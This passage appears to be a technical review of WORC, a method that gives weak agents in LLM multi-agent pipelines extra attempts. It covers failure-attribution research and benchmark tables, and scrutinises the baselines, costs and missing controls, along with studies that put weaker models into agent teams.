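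The formula gives every agent the same Qr, so the agents' scores differ only through the confidence they report. If the team solves four problems out of ten, an agent that always reports 0.9 earns 4.2 points, while one that always reports 0.1 earns 5.8. The confident agent would look critical even if it had solved all ten problems and its teammates had outvoted it on six. The three solvers also worked side by side on the same problem, so the test is little evidence about a chain in which each agent has a different job. Still, Gao and colleagues checked the choice of agent against what happens when an agent improves, and WORC needs the same check.

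### Tracing failures to an agent

A larger body of research examines failed runs to identify which agent caused each failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and published Who&When, a collection of annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

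This definition comes closer to identifying a bottleneck than a quality rating does, because it depends on the outcome of the run. Suppose a pipeline fails on 20% of tasks, and one agent is correctly labeled as the cause of half of those failures. Perfecting that agent would raise the success rate by at least ten percentage points. The gain could be larger, because when correcting either of two agents would have saved a run, only the earlier one counts as the cause.

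Recent methods differ mainly in how they analyze the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces the visible failure backward through the messages behind it, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges whether correcting each suspect step would have made the run succeed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) instead audits the handovers, checking whether the receiving agent misused good information or passed on a mistake it had received. In one of its examples, a program correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair reaches the final answer. The agent that misread the result is at fault, but someone who looked only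 at the final answer might blame a later agent.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the attribution method complete records, including what each agent received and wrote. In one condition, the method could also re-run the system to check its attributions. The table shows how often each approach identified the right agent and the right step without access to the task's correct answer.

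| Approach | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 58, one hand-built team | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Tracing errors backward | the same 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Random guess | 126, automatically built teams | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Tracing errors backward | the same 126 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Auditing handovers | 1,228, average of five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Complete records | 220 | 59.1% | 26.1% |
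| Complete records and re-runs | 220 | 60.6% | 27.6% |

When Chen and colleagues also supplied the correct answer, the scores in the last two rows rose to 65.9% and 66.7% for the agent, and to 30.3% and 33.3% for the step. A developer only needs to identify the agent to decide which one should get extra attempts, and the agent is easier to identify than the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act several times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The set closest to AgentChain comes from a software pipeline called MetaGPT. On that set, auditing handovers scored 65.4% for both the agent and the step.

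The 57.6% in the table is inflated because most of the 1,228 failures are artificial. *Who&When Pro* created them by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error, so the correct label is certain. On a team called Magentic-One, Guo and colleagues located 80.9% of the injected errors but only 31.0% of the natural ones, so natural errors seem much harder to spot. Training may help. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained on replayed and injected failures, that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points.

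Given enough runs, a method that is right two thirds of the time could still find the agent behind most failures, if its mistakes were spread evenly across the team. But if it tends to pick the agent whose output makes the error visible, more runs won't correct that bias.

Researchers also disagree about which agent to blame for a failure. Suppose a worker invents a fact and a checker lets it pass. Under the definition of the earliest decisive error, the worker is at fault. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until the checker missed the error. Their human annotators, working independently, agreed reasonably well but far from perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step). In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) criticise most existing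 methods for assuming that each failure has a single cause. A developer doesn't need to settle the question of blame, since it makes sense to improve the checker if that is easier than improving the worker.

### Trying a different output and running the rest

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that labelling finished transcripts can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They say that to support a causal claim, a researcher should stop the run partway, change only the suspected cause, and let the run continue. The same objection applies to EvalAgent's ratings, which also come from reading outputs.

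Several methods do intervene on an agent's output. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent redo one step, reruns the steps that follow and measures how the results change. It also uses Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors, to handle steps that matter only in combination. Its validation so far uses synthetic examples with known causes. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar method for teams, called C3, which keeps everything before one agent's message fixed, samples alternative messages and compares the results.

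This measurement suits WORC's purpose almost exactly, because an extra attempt is a new output from the same agent. If redrawing the second agent's output often makes a failed run succeed, and redrawing the fourth agent's rarely does, the second agent should get the extra attempts, regardless of how its work is rated.

In systems that use tools, a replayed run may not match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved copies of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. At the higher failure rate, 20 of 24 copies behaved differently from the original run, because the saved state left out the position of the random number generator. AgentChain's agents pass on only text, so a developer could restart the chain from any saved message.

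The test would not take too much computation, either. Redrawing the first agent's output means running all four agents, redrawing the second's means running three, and so on, so testing each agent once on one problem takes ten agent runs. Five redraws for each agent on ten problems would take 500. WORC's search takes 600, plus the ratings, if it reruns the pipeline for each of its five candidates in each of three iterations. The developer should choose problems that the pipeline got wrong, because those are the only answers another attempt can fix.

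## How the paper helps the weakest agent, and what it measured

Once WORC has a weight for each agent, it uses the weights to divide a fixed number of extra attempts among them. Agent i receives

mi = B × exp(τ(1 − wi)) / Σj exp(τ(1 − wj))

extra attempts, rounded to the nearest whole number. Here wi is the agent's weight, B is the total number of extra attempts, and τ (tau) controls how strongly the division favours agents with low weights.

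Only the differences between weights matter. If two agents have weights of 0.15 and 0.35, the weaker one's share before rounding is exp(0.20τ) times the stronger one's, which is 1.5 times when τ is 2 and 7.4 times when τ is 10. When τ is 0, all agents get the same share.

The table shows how the formula would divide eight or four extra attempts among agents with weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15.

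| B | τ | Weight 0.35 | Weight 0.30 | Weight 0.20 | Weight 0.15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With τ at 2, rounding removes the preference for weak agents, so WORC does the same as an even split. With τ at 10 and eight attempts, the weakest agent gets four. Rounding can also change the total, as in the last two rows.

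Bian and colleagues report neither τ nor B in their main text. For other settings, they refer readers to supplementary materials that don't seem to be public. Knowing τ would not be enough to work out the division, which also depends on how far apart the weights are. With weights of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23, a τ of 10 would favour the weakest agent over the strongest only as much as a τ of 2 does in the table. It is therefore unknown how strongly the experiments targeted weaker agents.

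The paper's pseudocode also differs from its text on a smaller point. In the pseudocode, agent i makes exactly mi attempts, so an agent with mi = 0 would have nothing to pass on. The text describes these attempts as additional, which implies that every agent also makes an ordinary first attempt. The experiments presumably followed the text.

### Choosing one output

Suppose the problem understanding agent has the lowest weight on the bakery problem and gets two extra attempts. Its first account of the problem mistakenly includes the sold rolls among those put into bags. The agent reads this account before writing a second one, and reads both before writing a third. VoteAgent, a language model with a scoring prompt, then rates the three accounts for logic, accuracy and coherence, and passes the highest-rated one to the step reasoning agent. If VoteAgent gives the account with the sold rolls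 the highest rating, the step reasoning agent doesn't receive the correct one.

VoteAgent scores outputs rather than counting votes, despite its name. Bian and colleagues describe its scoring as similar to EvalAgent's but mention no standard answers, which it could not consult in a fair test. They checked EvalAgent's ratings against human experts, using outputs sampled from many problems. VoteAgent has to distinguish between several outputs for the same problem, which is probably harder because the agent wrote each one after reading the others. The authors don't report how often VoteAgent picks a correct output when there is one.

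The value of a judge seems to depend on the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares ways of dividing a budget between producing answers and checking them. Extra calls to a judge didn't help on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, but leaving them out lowered the score by 2.6 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. WORC's gain on MATH may therefore come more from later attempts improving on earlier ones than from VoteAgent's choices.

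In *FutureWeaver*, Jung, Shi and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of remedy in general, arguing that repeated sampling from a single agent "merely amplifies that agent's behavior". They prefer to use the computation for routines in which several agents combine their work. "Merely" is too strong, since WORC's scores rose with no new exchange between the four workers, but the objection applies to an agent that keeps misreading the same kind of problem.

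When agents are shown their earlier attempts, giving all the extra attempts to one agent also takes more computation than spreading the same number across several. If four agents make one extra attempt each, they reread four earlier outputs in total. If one agent makes all four, it rereads one output, then two, then three, then four, for a total of ten.

### Scores on six benchmarks

Bian and colleagues ran AgentChain with and without WORC on six benchmarks and listed seven methods from other papers for comparison. The table includes two of those methods, chain of thought and Atom of Thoughts. In chain of thought, a single model writes out its reasoning before answering. Atom of Thoughts breaks a question into smaller ones that a model can answer separately. Among the benchmarks, BBH tests logic and the ability to follow algorithms, while HotpotQA and LongBench give partial credit for partly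 correct answers.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Atom of Thoughts | AgentChain | AgentChain with WORC | Gain from WORC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 78.3% | 83.6% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 6.0 |
| GSM8K | 90.9% | 95.0% | 92.4% | 95.9% | 3.5 |
| BBH | 78.3% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 86.9% | 5.8 |
| MMLU-CF | 69.6% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 1.4 |
| HotpotQA | 67.2% | 80.6% | 75.1% | 83.2% | 8.1 |
| LongBench | 57.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% | 68.4% | 4.1 |
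| Average | 73.6% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 82.2% | 4.8 |

WORC improved AgentChain on every benchmark. The gain was smallest on MMLU-CF, perhaps because another attempt can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. The authors emphasise WORC's lead of about six points over two of the outside methods, but Atom of Thoughts is only 1.4 points behind on average and slightly ahead on LongBench.

Even that comparison is doubtful. All 42 scores for the seven outside methods match, to the decimal, those in *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025). That paper ran the methods on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, while Bian and colleagues state that all methods in their comparison used GPT-4o. With so many exact matches, Bian and colleagues almost certainly reused the published numbers. Reusing baselines is common, but if AgentChain ran on the larger model, some of its lead comes from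 the model.

The table in the April 2026 paper also omits a version of Atom of Thoughts that picks the best of three runs. That version averages 81.4%, 0.8 points below WORC, but it beats WORC on BBH and LongBench.

Perhaps AgentChain ran on GPT-4o mini too, and the statement about GPT-4o is a mistake. We can check this roughly against each model's score when working alone. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, with no worked examples in the prompt, scored 71.9% on the test questions and 72.4% on a second set of similar difficulty. GPT-4o mini scored 66.0% and 65.3%. If AgentChain ran on GPT-4o, its four agents did no better than the model alone, even with extra attempts, but if it ran on GPT-4o mini, they did several points better. Prompts and question samples differ between the experiments, which can shift scores. With chain of thought, GPT-4o mini reached 69.6%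 in the Atom of Thoughts experiments, well above both *MMLU-CF* figures for that model.

WORC's results on other models make the main result look even odder. Bian and colleagues repeated the six benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano, and WORC averaged 85.3%, 81.0% and 82.1%. GPT-4.1 nano is the smallest model in its family, yet its average nearly matches the 82.2% reported for GPT-4o, and it scores higher on three of the six benchmarks.

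In each of these runs, all the agents used the same model, so the results don't show what happens when a weak model works with stronger ones. They also don't show how much WORC helped the three models, because there are no AgentChain scores on the same models to serve as a baseline.

The comparison between AgentChain with and without WORC is still meaningful if both versions ran on the same model, whichever it was.

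### Three other multi-agent systems

Bian and colleagues also added WORC to three existing systems. MetaGPT organises its agents like a software company. HIMA, designed for real-time strategy games, arranges its agents in a hierarchy. MAS² generates and adjusts its own team. For each system, they compared WORC with majority voting and with AFlow, a method that searches for a better workflow. The averages below cover MATH, BBH and HotpotQA.

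| System | Unchanged | With AFlow | With majority voting | With WORC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentChain | 79.1% | 81.3% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| MetaGPT | 80.9% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
| HIMA | 82.1% | 82.7% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| MAS² | 83.3% | 83.8% | 84.7% | 86.3% |

The MetaGPT row shows averages calculated from the paper's individual scores. The paper's printed averages are slightly different, and with them WORC's lead over majority voting is 2.3 points instead of 1.7.

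WORC came first in every row, which is decent evidence that the method is useful beyond the chain its authors designed. But the systems were less varied than you'd expect from their names, because the authors rewrote the systems' task prompts in AgentChain's style to make the comparison consistent.

The gains also shrink as the starting system improves, from 6.6 points on AgentChain to 3.0 on MAS². Better systems have fewer errors left to remove, but this explains only part of the difference, because WORC also removed a larger share of AgentChain's errors, nearly a third compared with about a fifth in each of the other systems. AgentChain may have had more mistakes that were easy to fix.

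In all four systems, majority voting alone produced about half of WORC's gain. Voting treats the agents equally, so that half didn't require finding a weak one. The paper's main text doesn't say how many votes each answer received. If WORC used more computation than voting did, targeting the weak agent accounts for less than the other half of the gain.

WORC's lead over voting varied a lot on HotpotQA. It was 4.2 points with AgentChain, but only 0.4 with MetaGPT and 0.8 with MAS².

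### What the extra attempts cost

WORC raised the average cost per benchmark by 81%, from 4.62 to 8.34 (the cost table gives no unit), with an average gain of 2.03 points. LongBench, which has long documents, accounts for two thirds of the added cost. On the other five benchmarks, the average cost rose by 75%, from 1.94 to 3.40.

These costs help estimate the missing value of B. AgentChain has four workers, so if every attempt cost the same, four extra attempts would double the cost and eight would triple it, before counting VoteAgent. The actual costs rose by 68% to 92%, so WORC probably used about four extra attempts per problem, possibly fewer.

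The costs may also indicate which agents received the extra attempts. In AgentChain, only the first two workers read the original problem, which on LongBench includes the documents. If the extra attempts had gone mainly to the last two workers, the cost of LongBench should have risen only a little, but it rose from 18 to 33. The first two workers therefore probably received a large share. This inference would fail if VoteAgent also read the documents when it compared outputs.

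Bian and colleagues don't report the cost of the simpler allocations or the single-agent methods, so a developer can't compare the approaches by cost per point of accuracy.

### More attempts or better aim

WORC has the agents make more attempts overall and gives more of them to the weak agents than to the strong ones. To separate these effects, Bian and colleagues compared WORC with two simpler rules. One gives each agent one extra attempt, and the other gives two to each of the two lowest-ranked agents and none to the rest. Both rules use four extra attempts in total, which is close to what WORC's costs suggest it used.

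The table shows the results, along with two different scores that the paper reports for AgentChain with no extra attempts.

| Benchmark | AgentChain, main results | AgentChain, cost analysis | One extra each | Two each for the lowest two | WORC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 81.0% | 83.9% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 87.0% |
| GSM8K | 92.4% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 95.9% |
| BBH | 81.1% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.9% |
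| MMLU-CF | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| HotpotQA | 75.1% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 83.2% |
| LongBench | 64.3% | 65.3% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| Average | 77.4% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 80.9% | 82.2% |

Based on the main results, splitting the attempts evenly raises the average by 2.6 points, so a little over half of WORC's 4.8-point gain comes without targeting specific agents. Concentrating the attempts on the two lowest-ranked agents adds another 0.9 points, and WORC's own way of dividing them adds the remaining 1.3.

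The three allocations rank in the same order on all six benchmarks, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance alone. AgentChain's reported variation between runs also wouldn't easily explain WORC's lead over the even split. These results are the paper's best evidence for giving weak agents more of the attempts. They are consistent with the earlier calculation, in which spreading attempts beat giving them all to one agent, because WORC's formula also spreads them when τ is moderate.

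The last 1.3 points are harder to interpret. The fixed rule already uses the agents' ranking, so WORC can improve on it only by dividing the attempts more finely or by making more of them. Without knowing B and τ, we can't tell which.

### Two scores for the same pipeline

This calculation changes with the second column of the table, taken from the cost analysis, where AgentChain with no extra attempts averages 79.7% instead of 77.4%. If that is its true score, giving every agent an extra attempt would add only 0.3 points, and almost all of WORC's advantage would come from targeting. On GSM8K, AgentChain would score higher without the even split than with it.

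The discrepancy is too large to be ordinary variation. If the ranges in the main results are standard deviations and the benchmarks vary independently, AgentChain's average should vary by only about 0.4 points between sets of runs, but the two averages differ by 2.3 points. WORC's average fell only from 82.2% in the main results to 81.7% in the cost analysis. The paper doesn't explain why the plain pipeline improved so much, or why its MMLU-CF score was identical in both.

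WORC adds either 4.8 or 2.0 points on average, depending on the baseline. Its lead over the even split is a better measure of what targeting achieves, because it doesn't depend on AgentChain's baseline. That lead is 2.2 points with WORC's score from the main results and 1.8 with its score from the cost analysis.

A third set of figures for MATH fits neither baseline. In their stability analysis, Bian and colleagues report that AgentChain's accuracy fluctuates between 75% and 80% over repeated runs, while WORC's stays between 87% and 87.5%. Those ranges imply a gain of 7 to 12.5 points, compared with 6.0 in the main results and 2.8 in the cost analysis.

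The authors present WORC's consistency as a benefit in its own right. Across the six benchmarks, AgentChain's scores varied by 0.97 points on average and WORC's by 0.32 to 0.42, depending on which swarm search set the weights. Consistency is useful to developers because an unpredictable pipeline is hard to rely on even if its average score is good.

But choosing among several attempts tends to make results steadier whichever agents get them, and the paper doesn't report the variation under the even split. The paper also describes the accuracies in the stability figure as averages over the three searches, but AgentChain uses no search. If each of WORC's points averages three runs and each of AgentChain's is a single run, averaging alone would make WORC's fluctuations about 1.7 times smaller.

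### Comparisons the authors did not run

The simplest missing control would give the strongest agent the extra attempts that WORC gives the weakest. Suppose WORC gives the four agents 1, 1, 2 and 4 extra attempts, with the most going to the agent it ranks lowest. A control run could reverse this order and change nothing else. If the control scored as well as WORC, weak agents would not be the reason for WORC's gain. If it scored no better than AgentChain without extra attempts, the paper's explanation would be much more convincing.

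Assigning the same four attempt counts to the agents at random would test WORC's prediction of the weakest agent. A random guess finds the weakest of four agents a quarter of the time, so WORC should clearly beat the average random assignment. The even split can't replace this control because it changes both how concentrated the attempts are and which agents get them.

*AgentTTS* comes closest to filling the gap. It measured how different pipeline stages respond to more samples. One pipeline it tested retrieves passages and then answers a question from them. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and a model merged the samples from each stage into one output.

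Small models performed poorly at the retrieval stage and improved only slightly with more samples, while a larger model did much better. At the answering stage, more samples helped small models up to a point. With good retrieved passages, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 10 samples. The researchers attribute the decline after that peak to small models' difficulty merging many candidates.

Retrieval with a small model is thus a weak link that extra attempts barely improve. The same experiments suggest that extra attempts can sometimes help more at the next stage. When retrieval was poor, the 8-billion-parameter model kept improving with more answering attempts and had not peaked at 90. But its best score stayed below the 70-billion-parameter model's worst, so extra attempts did not make up for its smaller size. The experiments cover one kind of pipeline and merge outputs instead of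 selecting one, but they show that a developer needs to know how much extra attempts help each agent as well as how weak it is.

Another useful experiment would put one weaker model into AgentChain, in each of the four jobs in turn. The experimenters could then check whether WORC identified the weakened agent. They would have to rerun the search each time, since the task signature does not depend on which models are used. The experiment would also show whether repeated attempts can compensate for a less able model, or only for a difficult job. Xu and colleagues have shown with their simulated software team that such a design is feasible.

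Finally, the paper has no single-agent baseline that uses as much computation as WORC. AgentChain needs at least four model calls for each problem, and with WORC it probably needs about eight, plus VoteAgent's calls. The closest baseline is self-consistency with five samples, which averages 75.5%, but those samples almost certainly came from GPT-4o mini. A fair control would have one copy of AgentChain's model answer repeatedly until it had used as many tokens as WORC, then select an answer. If it reached 82%, a developer could drop the pipeline and would not need to decide which agent to strengthen.

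WORC might well pass this test, since *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that well-configured multi-agent pipelines can beat single-agent methods with the same amount of computation. *MULTILOOP* (2026), which describes a method for improving teams of agents that search for information, has the same gap and acknowledges that extra computation may explain part of its gain.

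### Old models and no replication

All the models in the experiments were far behind the frontier by late 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two months before the paper appeared. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but the company plans to shut down both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027.

A newer model might make fewer of the mistakes that WORC corrects, or might make them at a different step. Which of the four jobs are weakest could also change, so the same agents might not be the ones that need help.

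No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The approaching shutdown will make it hard to determine which OpenAI model produced the main results, and an exact replication would also need the missing values of B and τ and the scoring prompts. DeepSeek-V3's weights are public, so researchers can still run the comparison on that model. They would need problems harder than GSM8K, where WORC already scored 98.2% with DeepSeek-V3.

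## Experiments that put one weaker model into a team

Other researchers gave one member of a team a weaker model and measured how much the result changed, a test missing from the April paper. Some also weakened several members at once, which shows how weaknesses combine.

### A software team with one weak member

Xu and colleagues used agents to study human teams because an experimenter can change an agent's ability without changing anything else. Their software team ran on MetaGPT. A product manager analyses the requirements, an architect designs the system, a project manager schedules the work, an engineer writes the code and a tester checks it. The engineer and the tester can do up to five rounds of debugging.

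Xu and colleagues had every team write the classic game Snake. They listed six functions the game should have and measured the completion rate as the share that worked. They ran each team about ten times. When all five members ran on Qwen Plus, the team completed all six functions. The researchers then switched one member at a time to the weaker Qwen1.5-32B.

| Weak member | Completion | Other effects |
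|---|---|---|
| Product manager | lower | varying losses in efficiency and cost |
| Architect | clearly lower | much higher cost |
| Project manager | lower | varying losses in efficiency and cost |
| Engineer | zero | plenty of code, but no working functions |
| Tester | lower | lower cost, more code per token |

A team made up entirely of Qwen1.5-32B agents also completed nothing. When a team had just one, the harm varied widely with that agent's job, and only the team with the weak engineer failed completely. If the weakest model set the level for the whole team, all of these teams would have failed completely.

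The weak tester saved money because it found fewer faults and sent less work back to the engineer. A developer who looked only at cost would have seen this as an improvement. With a weak engineer, the team kept producing code at a good rate, so its efficiency looked healthy even though the project failed. Xu and colleagues call this a "Sisyphus predicament".

The same pattern appeared in teams whose members all ran on a model slightly too weak for the job. Teams on the weakest models gave up early and wrote little. Completion falls to zero once ability drops below some threshold, so the engineer's total failure may be specific to this model and this game. With a slightly better model, the engineer might only have lowered the completion rate, as other members did.

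### Several weak members at once

Xu and colleagues then weakened the members one after another, starting with the product manager, until all five were weak. Teams with several weak members generally did worse than teams with any single one of those members weak. Under the minimum model, the additional weak members would cause no extra loss, because a team's performance depends only on its weakest member.

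The product model predicts the loss and its size. Under that model, replacing a strong architect with a weak one multiplies the team's success rate by the weak architect's rate divided by the strong one's, and the other members' rates cancel out. Let Ri be the completion rate with only member i weak, divided by the rate of the all-strong team. A team with several weak members should then have a relative completion rate of

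R = R1 × R2 × ...,

with one factor for each weak member. The measured rates came close to these products, and experiments with other pairs of models gave consistent results.

Only two of the five matching teams have completion rates that can distinguish the models. In the first team, only the product manager was weak, so the product of the team's factors is the number already measured. The last two teams included the weak engineer, whose factor is zero, so both models predict zero.

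Ten runs also give only a rough estimate. Suppose 80% of the functions work when only the product manager is weak, and 70% when only the architect is weak. With both weak, the minimum model predicts 70% and the product model 56%. A measured rate of 56% would have a standard error of 6 to 16 points, depending on how often the six functions fail together. Adding the two losses would predict 50%, which would be hard to distinguish from 56% with ten runs. Xu and colleagues compare the product model with the minimum model but not with the sum of the losses.

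The finding that weaknesses add up is therefore better supported than the exact formula. Xu and colleagues conclude that when a developer can't easily improve a weak member, strengthening others may partly make up for it. They did not test any member stronger than Qwen Plus, but their series of teams supports this conclusion when read in reverse, as upgrades. A team with a weak product manager, architect and project manager improved when two of the three got the better model, even if the most damaging of the three stayed weak. Such upgrades could not rescue a team with the weak engineer.

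Even the strong team did only slightly better than the best single model, which completed 95% of the functions alone. A weak member that lowered the team's score by more than five points therefore made the team worse than that model.

### A strong guide and a weak solver

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of two agents on three kinds of problem. On 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a guide outlined the reasoning and a solver worked out the answer. On 50 short programming problems from MBPP, the guide supplied the program's structure and the solver wrote the code. On 20 CVRP problems, which involve planning routes for delivery vehicles with limited capacity, one agent proposed routes and the other checked them. The CVRP score measured how close the routes came to the best possible.

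GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as the strong models. The weak ones were tiny by comparison: versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, according to the description of the experiments. (An earlier passage in the paper gives 1 and 3 billion.)

| Guide | Solver | GSM8K | MBPP | CVRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 84.0% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
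| GPT-4o | Qwen | 46.0% | 20.0% | 66.8% |
| Claude | Qwen | 48.0% | 22.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 58.0% | 26.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | Llama | 48.0% | 50.0% | 62.8% |
| Claude | Llama | 38.0% | 54.0% | 65.5% |
| Llama | Llama | 46.0% | 54.0% | 69.2% |
| Average, strong-strong | | 79.0% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Average, strong-weak | | 45.0% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Average, weak-weak | | 52.0% | 40.0% | 69.3% |

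A strong guide didn't help a weak solver, and on average the mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs of two weak models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cognitive overload, in which the weak model ignores, simplifies or misreads important parts of the strong model's complex reasoning. By their account, two weak models avoid this problem because they communicate at the same level.

The first part of the result is solid, since replacing a strong solver with a weak one lowered scores by 18 to 42 points on average. The evidence that mixed pairs did worse than weak pairs is less clear. On GSM8K, the average gap is 7 points with a standard error of about 6, and on MBPP the gap is half as large. Qwen solved five more of the 50 GSM8K problems when it guided itself than when Claude guided it. Still, mixed pairs did worse in ten of the twelve possible comparisons, which is some evidence that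 the guidance did harm.

The experiment also leaves out the fourth combination, a weak guide with a strong solver, so its results fit two explanations. The weakest member may set the limit whatever its job, in which case this pair would score as badly as the strong-weak pairs. Or the solver alone may be the bottleneck and the guide may hardly matter, in which case the pair would score close to 80%.

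### Does complex guidance overload a weak agent?

Wang and colleagues illustrate the overload with a rectangle that is 8 cm long and 3 cm narrower than its length. Two strong agents correctly find an area of 40 square centimetres. A weak solver with a strong guide answers 25, or 5 times 5. The paper attributes this to misreading the width, but the solver seems to have found the right width and used it for the length as well. Two weak agents answer 64, or 8 times 8, apparently ignoring the difference, so the solver with the strong guide seems to have used more of the problem.

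A more serious problem is that the same strong-weak scores also appear in the paper's second table as a "No-Guidance" baseline, which the paper defines as one agent working without guidance or collaboration. If that definition is right, the strong-weak pairs contained no strong guide, and their scores can't show that guidance overloads a model. The definition is probably wrong, since Llama's GSM8K score differs by ten points depending on which guide it is paired with. But then the paper has no score for a weak model working alone, which is the natural baseline for judging whether guidance helped or hurt.

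The data therefore don't establish the mechanism. A simpler explanation is that a model this small makes mistakes carrying out almost any plan. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by comparing the same solver's results with a simple outline, a complex outline with the same content, and no outline.

### Adjusting guidance to the weak agent

As a remedy, the strong agent adjusts its help to how well the weak agent seems to understand the problem. The weak agent answers first, and a program scores the answer's "understanding entropy". Scattered vocabulary and words such as "maybe" raise the score, while coherence, relevance and words such as "first" and "therefore" lower it. If the score is 2.0 or less, the strong agent only checks the answer and makes small corrections. Between 2.0 and 3.5, it suggests a framework, and above 3.5 it breaks the problem into small steps with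 examples. The weak agent then tries again, and the process repeats until the strong agent accepts the answer or the rounds run out. In the full version, the weak agent also sees up to three similar problems that the pair has already solved.

| Task | Baseline | Chain of thought | Adjusted guidance | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% | 69.0% |
| MBPP | 36.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 46.0% |
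| CVRP | 65.0% | 66.6% | 71.6% | 81.3% |

The gain was largest for Claude guiding Llama on GSM8K, from 38% to 78% with the solved examples. On MBPP, adjusted guidance alone did no better than chain of thought.

These gains are large enough to matter, but they may have little to do with matching the guidance to the agent, because the method also gives the weak agent several attempts and a strong checker that decides when to stop. The agents used about 2.5 to 2.9 rounds per problem on GSM8K and fewer than two on MBPP, where the gain was smallest. A fair control would use the same checker and allow the same number of rounds, but always give the most detailed guidance.

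The adjustment rule also seems to do the opposite of what was intended. Wang and colleagues lower both thresholds by 0.2 after each round, up to a total of 0.6, intending the strong agent to intervene less as the weak one improves. But a lower threshold makes it harder to qualify for light guidance, so an answer that scores 1.9 gets light guidance in the first round and moderate guidance in the second. Because the score measures style, a weak agent that writes an orderly wrong answer may also appear to understand.

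Part of the gain from solved examples is hard to explain. When GPT-4o guided Qwen on the delivery routes, the pair used stored examples only 3.33% of the time, yet its score rose by 14.1 points. There were only 20 problems, so chance probably accounts for much of the rise.

Changing the order of work may be a simpler remedy. In a variant for the programming tasks, one agent writes the code and the other checks and improves it. This variant averaged 73.0% without any adjusted guidance, twice the original's 36.5%, though the comparison is fair only if both averages cover the same pairs. The same change made almost no difference on GSM8K, which is surprising because a strong reviewer should have corrected many of a weak solver's answers.

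### The missing combination, with newer models

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, paired a planner with a worker and tested all four combinations of two 2026 Qwen3.5 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. The table shows accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial documents.

| | Weak worker | Strong worker |
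|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Strong planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

A weak worker scored 8.7 points lower with a strong planner than with a weak one. The percentages seem to come from a test of 150 questions, in which case the drop would be a little under two standard errors. The experiment with GPT-4o and Claude also found a drop, so two separate experiments now hint at the same effect. But a strong worker did no worse with a weak planner, so the worker limits the team on these questions.

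Jiang and colleagues find that the limiting role varies by task type, so this result doesn't show that planners are unimportant in general.

### Weaker members that cost nothing, or even help

Other 2026 experiments also include weak members that don't hold their teams back. *GeoFaham* (2026) describes a team of agents that analyses maps and satellite images after disasters. It reports a score of 0.959 with GPT-5.1 in every role, 0.964 when two agents with narrow retrieval jobs stayed on the older GPT-4o, and only 0.808 with GPT-4o in every role. Fetching a specified map is presumably easy enough for the older model to do as well as the newer one.

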